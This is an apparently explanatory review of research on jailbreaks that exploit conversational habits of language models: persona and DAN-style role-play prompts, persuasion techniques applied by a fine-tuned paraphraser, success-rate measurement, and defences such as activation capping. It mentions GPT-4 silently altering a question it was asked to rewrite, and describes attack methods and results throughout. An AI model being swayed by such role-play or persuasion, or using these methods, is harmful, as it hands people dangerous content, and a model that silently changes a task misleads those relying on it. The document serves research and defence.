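# Jailbreaks that exploit human conversational habits in language models: persuasion, role-play and social framing

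## What these attacks are and how their success is counted

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and produces a likely continuation, one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and other chat assistants run on such models. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are unreadable strings of characters. Others read like messages from a person who cites a job title, tells a sad story or claims to be owed a favour, and it is not obvious why a program should respond to rank, sympathy or flattery.

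### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pre-training, by far the largest stage. The developer feeds the model a very large body of mostly human text (web pages, books, forum threads) and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, only to raise the probability it gives to each next word in that text. A model that has only been pre-trained has no settled habit of helping or refusing. Given a dangerous question, it continues the text as a page containing that question might, with an answer, a scolding, or more questions.

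Post-training turns this text-continuing model into an assistant. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, which begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example conversations with good replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows. People compare replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some of the training examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. From these, the model learns to refuse most requests that resemble them, but it may answer requests that resemble them less. Many commercial products also add guardrails, separate filters that screen incoming messages and outgoing replies, though many experiments test the model without them.

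### Attacks in plain prose

An implicit pattern attack is a jailbreak that relies on a social or conversational cue the model learned from human text. The pattern is implicit because no programmer wrote it as a rule. If a model gives doctors fuller answers than strangers, it learned to do so from examples.

In a cipher attack, the attacker encodes the request, scrambles its letters or translates it into a language that is rare in the training data, hoping that the model can still decode the meaning even though its refusal training never covered text in that form. Optimised character strings resemble conversation even less. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method, uses the model's own gradients (the derivatives that also drive training) to pick characters that make a compliant reply more likely when added to a request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used GCG in *Concerns in Benchmarking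 Jailbreaks* to optimise a 20-token suffix over 250 steps. GCG strings are usually gibberish to a human reader, who would understand every word of an implicit pattern attack and could often name the social tactic behind it.

Neither this label nor the related terms are standard. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, wrote of persuasion and proposed treating models as "human-like communicators". Nearly two years later, *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (2025) presented the "psychological jailbreak" as a new paradigm, though the main new step is profiling the target with harmless questions before choosing how to manipulate it. *PsychJail* (2026) uses the same term in its title. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies that also reports new experiments, list "psychological manipulation", fictional scenarios and role-play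 as three separate model vulnerabilities. Giarrusso and colleagues also put persuasion in one family and impersonation and fiction in another.

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) extracted attacks from 932 papers and found one algorithm, GCG, under 29 different names. Looser ideas such as "emotional appeal" are probably named at least as inconsistently. Their own scheme sorts attacks by the defence each one gets around. Obfuscation gets past input filters, while "persuasion and deception", which includes what they call social-engineering framings, gets around the model's trained restraint. Of the 377 fine-grained attack types meant to get past safety training, they place 108, more than a quarter, under persuasion and deception and 125 under obfuscation.

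### The inheritance account

Most of these papers explain the effect of cues like rank or kinship roughly as follows. In human text, people respond differently to a boss, a stranger, a friend in trouble or someone they have already said yes to. To predict such text well, a model has to learn which replies follow which cues. Safety training then makes the model comply with harmful requests less often, but it may not teach the model to ignore who is asking and how.

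Giarrusso and colleagues state as background that models trained on human dialogue acquire its patterns of social influence, and that attackers can use them. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025) more cautiously hypothesize that models trained on human text "may respond more compliantly" to persuasive prompts.

An invented example makes the second half precise. Suppose that in human text people hand over some piece of information 30% of the time when a stranger asks and 70% of the time when a relative asks, and that a pre-trained model reproduces both rates. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so the odds of compliance are 0.43 for the stranger and 2.33 for the relative. Their ratio, the odds ratio, is about 5.4. Now let safety training divide all odds of compliance by 20:

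$$\text{stranger: } \frac{0.43}{20} \approx 0.021 \;\Rightarrow\; 2.1\% \qquad\qquad \text{relative: } \frac{2.33}{20} \approx 0.117 \;\Rightarrow\; 10.4\%$$

Both rates have fallen sharply, and the model looks far safer. The odds ratio is still 5.4, because the training divided both odds by the same number. This subtracted about 3.0 from both log-odds, and claiming to be a relative still adds 1.7.

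The gap between stranger and relative shrank from 40 percentage points to about 8, but the ratio of the two rates grew from 2.3 to about 5, so whether the cue got weaker depends on the measure. A paper could honestly report the change in different ways, so it helps to check which measure it uses.

The common divisor is an assumption that could be wrong in either direction. If the training examples included many relatives asking for the same information and being refused, the model might learn to comply with both askers only 2.1% of the time, and the odds ratio would fall to 1. If the examples were mostly blunt requests from unidentified askers, the relative's odds might drop only fivefold, which would leave compliance at 32% and raise the odds ratio to about 22. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) describes this second case when it says its attacks target conversational structures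 that are common in pre-training data but thinly covered in safety training.

*Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* instead attributes the attacks' success to optimising models for human-like consistency, which need not involve pre-training. Only experiments that separate the training stages can settle whether pre-training is responsible. The idea that safety training reduces compliance without eliminating it resembles a hypothesis from Nguyen and colleagues, who repeatedly gave models unmodified harmful requests. They suggest "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", but their study covers three small models and does not isolate social cues.

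### What carries the request, and how the attacker found the prompt

The successful role-play attacks reported in papers usually combine a role that frames the request with some procedure for finding the exact wording. People often credit the result to the role alone.

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, keep the two apart. They built a system that turns published jailbreak papers into working code, applied it to 30 attacks, and labelled each attack on two independent axes. The carrier is the framing that packages the request. They distinguish five:

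- linguistic reframing, such as a paraphrase or a change of tense
- contextual wrappers, which include roles, stories and documents to analyse
- formal wrappers, such as code or equations
- obfuscation, where the model has to reconstruct the request from a cipher or a masked text
- mixed pools that combine several of these

The search axis describes how the attack produces and selects its prompts. Roles and stories turn up with every kind of search, as a count of the labels for the two largest carrier classes makes plain:

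| Search family | What the attack does | Contextual wrappers | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | Builds one prompt and sends it | 4 | 7 |
| Stochastic sampling | Draws several random variants, keeps a winner | 1 | 3 |
| Stateful selection | Adapts from its own history, ignoring the target's replies | 1 | 1 |
| Victim-in-the-loop | Queries the target model repeatedly and revises the prompt | 5 | 0 |

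DeepInception and PAIR are two well-known attacks that wrap a request in a context such as a story. DeepInception sends the target model (the model under attack, also called the "victim") a single prompt that nests stories inside one another. PAIR searches for a prompt that works by having a second language model, the attacker model, write prompts, read the target's responses and try again. If PAIR does better than DeepInception on some target, the story element alone can't explain it, because both attacks have one. A fair test of a social cue would keep the search the same and change only the cue.

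An attack's success rate can also depend on which model helps write it. Hong and colleagues ran ABJ, an attack in which an assistant model writes a role description, against the open model Qwen3-8B with four different assistants. The success rate was 27% when Qwen3-8B wrote the descriptions itself and 61% when an older chat model, Vicuna-13B, wrote them. Vicuna never refused to write them, while two of the other assistants sometimes did.

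The scheme fits the attacks in this field imperfectly. It has no carrier for persuasion itself, so a bare appeal to sympathy or expertise, with no story around it, would have to go under contextual wrappers or reframing. The search axis also covers only what happens while the attack is running. A learned attacker, meaning a model already trained to produce successful prompts, would therefore count as single-pass if it sends one message, even if its training used many thousands of queries.

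### Attack success rate

Nearly every paper reports its results as an attack success rate, or ASR. Take $n$ harmful requests $q_1, \dots, q_n$, wrap each one in the attack, and collect the target's replies $y_1, \dots, y_n$. A judge $J$, which can be a person or a program, gives each reply a 1 if it counts as compliance and a 0 if it does not. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, y_i).$$

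When an attack can try several times, a request usually scores 1 if any reply passes, so the success rate depends a good deal on the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading here, because the rate measures the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. People who quote the percentage also tend to leave out two other details.

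**The judge.** Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with three judges. Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A fine-tuned classifier gives a risk score learned from human preferences between replies. The third judge is a language model, Qwen3-30B, following a published rubric called StrongREJECT. It decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5, and combines them:

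$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A score above 0.5 counts as a success, so ratings of 4 and 3 are enough, but two 3s fall just short. The table combines results from 50 requests on each of three models.

| Prompt | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive paraphrase | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
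| Unmodified request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The attacks had different numbers of tries, so it is safer to compare judges on the same attack than to compare attacks with each other. Translation's success rate drops from 96% to under 3% depending on the judge, partly because 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies that the researchers checked by hand had only translated the request back into English. Those replies contain no refusal phrase, but they give no help either. For the conversational attacks, the classifier disagrees with the other judges and found no successes for nested fiction on any of the three models. The narrative form may be causing it to misjudge replies, but nobody has checked the individual replies against independent labels, so the study can't show which judge is wrong.

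Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what judge error does to a single-attempt rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of successes, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, the judge misses more successes than it raises false alarms (a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 would fit), so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it raises more false alarms than it misses successes (a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 would fit), so the reported rate is 60%. The reported rates differ by 14 percentage points even though the models are equally vulnerable.

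Success rates also depend on which version of the request the judge is given. Hong and colleagues took saved replies to the ABJ role-description attack and had the same classifier score them twice. It marked 83 to 94% of the replies as harmful when given the full attack prompt as the description of the harmful behaviour, but only 3 to 18% when given the plain original request. A reply may match the attack prompt well and still do little of what the original request asked for.

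**Baseline compliance** is how often the target model complies with the same request when it is unmodified. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the rubric judge gave nested fiction similar success rates on Llama 2 (30%) and Vicuna (32%), but Llama 2 complied with none of the unmodified requests and Vicuna with 24% of them. Nested fiction therefore raised compliance by 30 percentage points on Llama 2 and by 8 on Vicuna. With 50 requests in the study, an 8-point difference is four requests.

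Hong and colleagues define "ASR lift" as the attack success rate minus the baseline, which is the rate of harmful replies without an attack. The lift is a net figure. On Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 14% to an average of 44% across 16 attacks, which turned 35.9% of requests from safe replies to harmful ones and 5.9% from harmful to safe. The shift from harmful to safe can be large. Baselines for the 11 models ranged from 0% for GPT-5.2 to 55.2% for Ministral-8B, on a set of 100 requests, half of them chosen because they were easy to get answered. On Ministral-8B the same 16 attacks averaged only 24.8%, about 30 points below the baseline. The researchers attribute part of this drop to prompts in code or scrambled text that the small model failed to parse, so a low success rate there reflects a failure to understand more than caution.

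A baseline can also be high because some of the requests aren't really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a benchmark of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Without any attack, models complied between 31% and 52% of the time. Several of the adult-content prompts were ordinary questions about how dating apps or subscription sites work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not in two.

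## Role-play: persona prompts and what they change inside the model

In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to answer as someone else. The best-known example is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a character that users invented within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They told ChatGPT to speak as DAN, who they said did not have to follow the usual rules. People shared the prompt on forums, rewrote it when it stopped working and numbered the versions.

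### Prompts that users shared

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The earliest DAN prompt they found appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached Discord about a month later. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 continued for more than 100 days. When the researchers mapped the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to ordinary requests to play a character in a game or story, so a filter based on meaning would have trouble telling the two apart.

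*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) sorted 78 prompts from a jailbreak-sharing site into ten patterns of three types: pretending, attention shifting and privilege escalation. Pretending keeps the question but changes its setting, for example by giving the model a character or a mock experiment. Attention shifting changes the task, for example from answering a question to continuing a text. In privilege escalation, the user claims that the model is running in a mode without restrictions. A prompt can belong to more than one type, and 76 of the 78 involved pretending.

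They combined each prompt with 40 forbidden questions, sent every combination five times to GPT-3.5 and to GPT-4 (31,200 queries), and judged the answers by hand. By their counts, 87.2% of attempts succeeded on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% on GPT-4, although the paper's text reports 87.2% as the GPT-4 rate. Both figures are too high because two of the eight topics (political campaigning and government decisions) turned out to be unrestricted, and the models answered every query on them. Without those topics, the rates are 82.9% for GPT-3.5 and 66.1% for GPT-4.

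The study includes few prompts that don't assign a character, so this result doesn't prove that role-play works. The published counts imply that 70 of the 78 prompts assigned a character. The 87.4% success rate for character role-play is therefore close to the rate for the whole collection.

Users of the DAN prompts adapted quickly. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, and version 9.0, posted nine days later, succeeded in all 200. Fifty of each 200 attempts were on unrestricted topics, so on the questions ChatGPT was supposed to refuse, successes rose from 43 of 150 to all 150. Liu and colleagues attribute the older version's failures to OpenAI having learned to block it.

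*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found much lower success rates than Liu and colleagues did, using a larger collection of 448 prompts and 161 questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. Prompts that had the model play a person or act out a scene (141 prompts) succeeded 24% of the time, and prompts that had it simulate another AI, such as DAN (218 prompts), succeeded 27% of the time. All five categories of prompt in the study fell between 20% and 29%, even though any reply short of an outright refusal counted as a success. The two studies used different prompts, questions and model versions, so we can't tell which of these differences accounts for the gap.

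Yu and colleagues took the most successful prompt in their collection, which gave the model an amoral character, and altered one element at a time while asking for misinformation. Renaming the character made little difference. Deleting every mention of its immoral traits cut the success rate by almost half, and so did deleting the instruction never to refuse. That instruction isn't really part of the role, since anyone could put it in a prompt that has no character. So both the persona and the direct instructions contributed to this prompt's success, though the evidence comes from only one prompt and one kind of content.

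The same team asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked. Half rated themselves as novices at jailbreaking and half as more expert, and half of each group could use ChatGPT as a helper. Of the 46 novices, 39 started by asking directly, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. Although the researchers had shown nobody an example, some novices came up with role-play or a respectable-sounding excuse on their own. One excuse, new to the researchers, was that the fake story would protect people, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer. The more expert group mostly borrowed from known prompts and did better overall. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12). The task was fairly easy, though, as misinformation was also the topic on which the shared prompts had worked best.

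### Personas written by a model

By late 2023, attackers no longer had to write the characters by hand. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, used GPT-4 to write them. For each of 43 kinds of forbidden content, GPT-4 proposed five characters who would plausibly go along with a request, then wrote three prompts to assign each character. With three replies per prompt, this produced 45 replies per category and 1,935 per target model. The attack did not use the target's replies to refine its prompts, unlike search methods that start from role-play templates and keep revising them.

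| Share of harmful replies | Claude 2 | GPT-4 | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.40% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| Question with persona | 61.03% | 42.48% | 35.92% |

The researchers tried out their method on GPT-4 only, so the results on the other two models are a case of transfer. (One passage in the paper swaps the Claude 2 and Vicuna figures, but its abstract and its results table agree with the numbers above.)

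Shah and colleagues describe the change on GPT-4 as a 185-fold increase. I would be a mistake to lean on that ratio.

The baseline comes from 860 replies, 20 per category, so 0.23% is two harmful replies. One more would have lowered the ratio from 185 to about 120, and one fewer would have raised it to about 365. GPT-4 also judged the replies. On 300 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, it was usually right when it flagged one as harmful but missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the measured rate with persona prompts is probably too low. If those error rates hold throughout, the true rate for GPT-4 is closer to 59%.

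A bigger problem is that several of the printed example questions are innocuous. One asks about the roles of men and women in society, and another asks for lesser-known facts about current events. Without a persona, a model can answer them harmlessly; the persona makes the answer sexist or conspiratorial. The judge only had to decide whether a reply contained harmful content on the topic, so voicing a nasty character's opinion was enough to count as a success. This fits the results across the three models, where the categories with the highest rates included xenophobia (96%), disinformation campaigns (83%) and sexism (81%). A low baseline in this study can therefore reflect harmless answers as well as refusals, and some successful attacks may have had no refusal to overcome. Some attacks did yield real instructions, including for making drugs, when a person edited the prompts and kept the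 conversation going.

### How later models respond

OpenAI's models did get better at resisting the shared prompts. Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the eleven largest families in their collection and tried them with 390 questions on 13 forbidden topics. They repeated the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5:

| GPT-3.5 version | Question alone | Average shared prompt | Best shared prompt |
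|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The high baseline comes largely from topics such as political lobbying and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 usually answered anyway. The March version answered 5% of questions about illegal activity when they were asked plainly and 52% when they were placed inside a shared prompt.

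By November, putting a question inside a typical shared prompt made an answer only a quarter as likely as asking directly. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 inside one of the failed prompts. A model that had learned to keep its rules while playing a character would have done the sum. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts, which seems to have relied heavily on their exact wording. Randomly misspelling 5% of the words raised the average success rate to 38.8%, though it took about seven misspelt variants on average to beat the original.

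Persona prompts still worked on open-weight (downloadable) models released in 2024 and 2025. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) reused the persona prompts of Shah and colleagues on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With these prompts, 65.3% to 88.5% of replies were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions were asked alone. In their 2025 taxonomy, Giarrusso and colleagues still count role-play among the most used approaches. None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of 2026, so they don't show how well those models resist persona prompts.

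### One direction for "how much like the assistant"

Lu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what a persona changes inside those three models. As a model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text so far. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They have found that some traits of the output, such as positive or negative sentiment, correspond roughly to directions in this space, and that moving the point along one of these directions changes the trait.

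The team drew up 275 roles, including lawyer, gamer, oracle and ghost, with five instructions for playing each one. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model sorted the replies by how fully the target model had taken on the role, and the researchers discarded those in which it had not. They then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one vector for each role, or two if the model sometimes became the character completely and sometimes played it while still calling itself an AI. This produced between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

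Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, in order. The first direction was almost the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at the other. The researchers then added the model's ordinary replies, given without any role. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, these replies lay 0.03 from the nearer end of the first direction, but at least 0.27 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. The characters a model can play therefore seem to differ most in how much they resemble its default one.

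For their experiments, the researchers used a simpler calculation that gives a similar direction. They took the average activation of the default assistant and subtracted the average over all fully played roles:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

Here $R$ is the number of those roles, and $v$ is the Assistant Axis. The position of a reply is the projection of its activations $h$ onto $v$, written $\langle h, v\rangle$. A high value means the model is close to its usual persona.

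The axis leaves out most of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies, since all the persona directions together account for only 19% to 34% of it. A similar structure exists in Gemma before post-training, which matters for the dispute over where the weakness comes from.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the activations along it, a technique known as steering. They first tried roles that the models normally play while still admitting to being an AI. When steered away from the assistant end, Qwen, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma produced mystical prose when pushed further. Steering towards the assistant end during persona jailbreaks significantly reduced harmful replies but raised refusals only slightly, because the models usually still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer.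 For example, when Llama was steered this way and asked, in the role of an extremist, how to disrupt polluting businesses, it suggested organising boycotts.

### What a position predicts, and which conversations move it

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether position predicts harm. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten unrelated questions. In the second, it was asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm (the correlation squared).

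Much of the rest depends on the character. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Harmful replies very rarely followed replies at the assistant end. Distance from the assistant seems to make harmful answers possible, and the character's traits help determine whether they occur. This agrees with the earlier experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which a character's traits mattered much more than its name.

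A model can also move away from the assistant end without any attack, which the researchers call persona drift. They had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. All three target models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The models moved most after messages that pressed them to reflect on their own workings, asked what their experience felt like, revealed emotional distress or requested a particular literary voice. Clearly defined tasks and technical questions kept them near the assistant end.

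The model's position after each reply depends mostly on the user's latest message, which suggests that "drift" doesn't build up slowly, as the word implies. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Long conversations can still cause drift, because each message builds on the ones before.

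One example shows the effect in reverse. A jailbreak made Qwen play an information broker involved in insider trading, and its position moved far from the assistant end. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and the position returned to the normal range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful requests, but when the user next asked about a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs.

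### Activation capping

If harmful replies happen mostly away from the assistant end, one defence is to keep the model from going there. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. At selected layers, it replaces the activations $h$ as follows, where $\tau$ is a threshold:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the threshold is 5. For a token at position 7, $\min(2, 0) = 0$, so nothing changes. For a token at position 2, the minimum is −3, and subtracting −3 times $v$ moves the token up to exactly 5. Despite its name, the cap works as a floor. Ordinary steering pushes on every token, but the cap changes nothing while the model stays near its usual character.

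The team tested this on Qwen and Llama but not Gemma. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in a large set of role-played and ordinary replies, roughly the default assistant's average. The best results came from capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to late part of each model.

The safety test used 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a harmful question from the dataset of Shah and colleagues. The replies were scored by a judge model that had agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. The researchers also ran four benchmarks, on instruction following (541 problems), general knowledge (1,400), school mathematics (1,000) and emotional intelligence (171). They found no overall loss of performance, and some settings slightly improved a few scores.

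A 60% cut is large, but it's relative. If the unprotected rate is between 65% and 89%, the capped models still give harmful replies to roughly 26% to 35% of the persona prompts. The researchers also chose the layers and the threshold by comparing settings on these same evaluations, then checked the best setting on a handful of conversations. In those conversations, the capped models stopped encouraging a user's delusions and recognised signs of suicidal distress that the uncapped ones had missed. These results are encouraging, but they don't replace a test on new jailbreaks. None of the benchmarks measures how well a model writes fiction or plays a requested role, the abilities that keeping it close to the assistant character would most likely harm. Capped Qwen did still agree to play the information broker while refusing to take part in the character's crimes.

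The three models were open-weight and mid-sized, and none was a frontier model. They were not trained for long step-by-step reasoning, except that Qwen has a mode for it, which the researchers switched off. The "users" in the long conversations were also language models. Only someone who controls the running model, such as its developer, can cap its activations, so a company that rents the model through an interface could not use this defence.

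### A new character or a disguised request?

There are two common explanations for why role-play gets around refusals. The first is that the persona replaces the assistant. Post-training taught one character to refuse, and the prompt elicits a different one. The second is that the fiction disguises the request, so the model treats a question about malware as part of a plot. Early studies used both explanations without testing either. Liu and colleagues wrote that in a pretending prompt the model knows it is answering within a game, but they said of their own example that the model believes its answers serve only the experiment in the story.

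The two explanations predict different changes inside the model. If fiction hides the harm in a request, the model's internal signal that the request is harmful should weaken when a story surrounds it. If the persona replaces the assistant, that signal can remain, and the change should appear in how the model represents the character who is answering.

The two-turn experiment on the Assistant Axis favours replacement. The role from the first turn still affected the answer to the harmful question in the second, even though that question had no story around it to hide its purpose. The test isn't perfectly clean, because at least one question asks about strategies "you employ" and so already addresses the model as a criminal.

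Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, come closest to a direct test. They paired each harmful request with a handwritten harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into the same role-play prompt. Subtracting the average activations of the harmless requests from those of the harmful ones gives a contrast. Let $r$ be that contrast for plain requests and $\delta$ the contrast inside the role-play. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

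$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

A score near 1 means that role-play has left the original contrast intact, and a score near 0 means that the contrast has mostly disappeared. The score was measured at the words of the request and at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply, just before the model writes anything.

Across three model families and four role-play prompts, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but shrank at the start of the reply. Where the comparison was possible, it was weaker when role-play had overturned a refusal than when the model still refused. The information separating the two kinds of request was therefore still present but had less influence on the answer, which is hard to explain if role-play simply disguises harmful requests as harmless. However, a harmful request and its harmless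 counterpart must differ in some words, so part of the contrast at the request could remain even if the model no longer treated the request as dangerous.

The researchers also added the missing contrast back at the start of the reply, and the model refused again. This shows that the activations at this point influence refusal, but it does little to show which of the two explanations is right, because a push towards refusal would probably work whatever caused the compliance.

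Their other main result does not fit easily with either explanation, because a role-play jailbreak can evidently rely on more than a change of character. They split each prompt into a persona, a scenario and a set of instructions, and tested all eight combinations. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with the others. Two of the changes they studied most closely, in Llama 3.1 8B, added a scenario to instructions or instructions to a scenario, with no persona present.

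*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* offers a way to separate persona from fiction.

This 2026 paper describes a defence that strengthens a model's internal refusal direction. The defence reduced the success rate of purely fictional framing to 16.5%, but role-play with a persona still succeeded 38% of the time in a comparable setting. The persona added a separate component to the activations. Suppressing only that component left the success rate at 79.5%, because the model dropped the character but still didn't refuse. Strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona together reduced the rate to 17.5%.

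So a persona seems to do something that a story alone doesn't, and removing it doesn't automatically bring back an assistant that refuses. However, the persona component pointed away from refusal only in models that don't use the transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models. In transformers, the persona component and refusal were aligned, so the case for treating them separately is weaker there.

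Other work supports the idea that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. *HARC* (2026) compares the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and finds that they diverge most in the late layers. It hypothesises that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports such cases, in which the refusal signal drops while the model still represents the request as harmful. In the same tests, persuasive prompts sometimes made the model represent a harmful request as harmless. Disguise may therefore explain some persuasion attacks better than it explains role-play.

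## Forty persuasion techniques applied by an automatic paraphraser

A user can also try to persuade a model without giving it a character to play. In 2023 a Reddit user shared the "grandma exploit", an emotional appeal that got a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb. Zeng and colleagues tested such appeals systematically in a study they presented at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024. Most later work on persuasion jailbreaks borrows their list of techniques, their method or both.

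### The list of techniques

The researchers collected 40 techniques from psychology, communication research, sociology and marketing. Each has a name, a definition and a worked example in which someone urges a smoker to quit. The paper says the techniques fall under 13 strategies, although its table lists 15. The credibility strategy, for instance, covers endorsements by experts or authorities and testimonials from ordinary people. Other strategies cover norms, relationships, emotions and scarcity. The researchers label nine techniques unethical, including threats, false promises and misrepresentation, because they have negative effects on the person being persuaded.

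Some of these techniques don't fit into one message. Foot-in-the-door, for example, means getting someone to agree to something small before asking for something larger. The study sent every prompt in a fresh conversation, so it tested a single message that imitated the technique. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques depend on earlier turns.

### Training the paraphraser

Writing thousands of persuasive requests by hand would take too long, so the team first asked GPT-4 to write them. GPT-4 sometimes refused, and sometimes it changed the question without flagging the change. For example, it turned a question about self-harm into a persuasive request for healthier ways to cope.

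The team therefore fine-tuned a separate model, GPT-3.5, on 120 examples. They found one wording that got GPT-4 to cooperate on a single request, about an incendiary weapon, and collected three persuasive versions of it for each technique. The paraphraser takes any request and the name of a technique and returns a persuasive version. It worked on other topics even though all its training examples were about the same weapon.

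For a first scan, GPT-4 wrote three harmful requests for each of 14 risk categories in OpenAI's usage policy. The paraphraser rewrote each of these 42 requests 20 times with each of 40 techniques, and the team sent the resulting 33,600 prompts to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. In an earlier study, this judge had agreed well with human raters (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

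GPT-3.5 refused all the plain requests, but some persuasive prompts worked in every category. They worked most often for fraud and illegal activity, and less often for hate, harassment and violence. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats were among the least effective.

The best technique also depended on the topic. Logical appeal worked very well for legal advice that only a lawyer should give and less well for political campaigning, while negative emotional appeals showed the opposite pattern. Each combination of technique and topic had 60 prompts based on only three requests, so one unusually easy request could shift a result by a third. The overall ranking of techniques is therefore more trustworthy than the result for any one combination.

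### Up to 400 prompts per request

The 92% figure comes from a second experiment, in which the team fine-tuned a new paraphraser on 230 prompts that had succeeded in the scan. They tested it on five models with 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The paraphraser was a simple forerunner of the attackers that later researchers trained by reinforcement learning.

In this experiment, one "trial" runs through the 40 techniques and stops as soon as the judge gives a score of 5. Three trials allow up to 120 prompts per request, and ten allow up to 400. PAIR, which revises its prompts based on the target's replies, also had up to 120 queries.

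| Target model | Persuasion, up to 120 prompts | PAIR, up to 120 prompts | Persuasion, up to 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68% | 30% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 42% | 94% |
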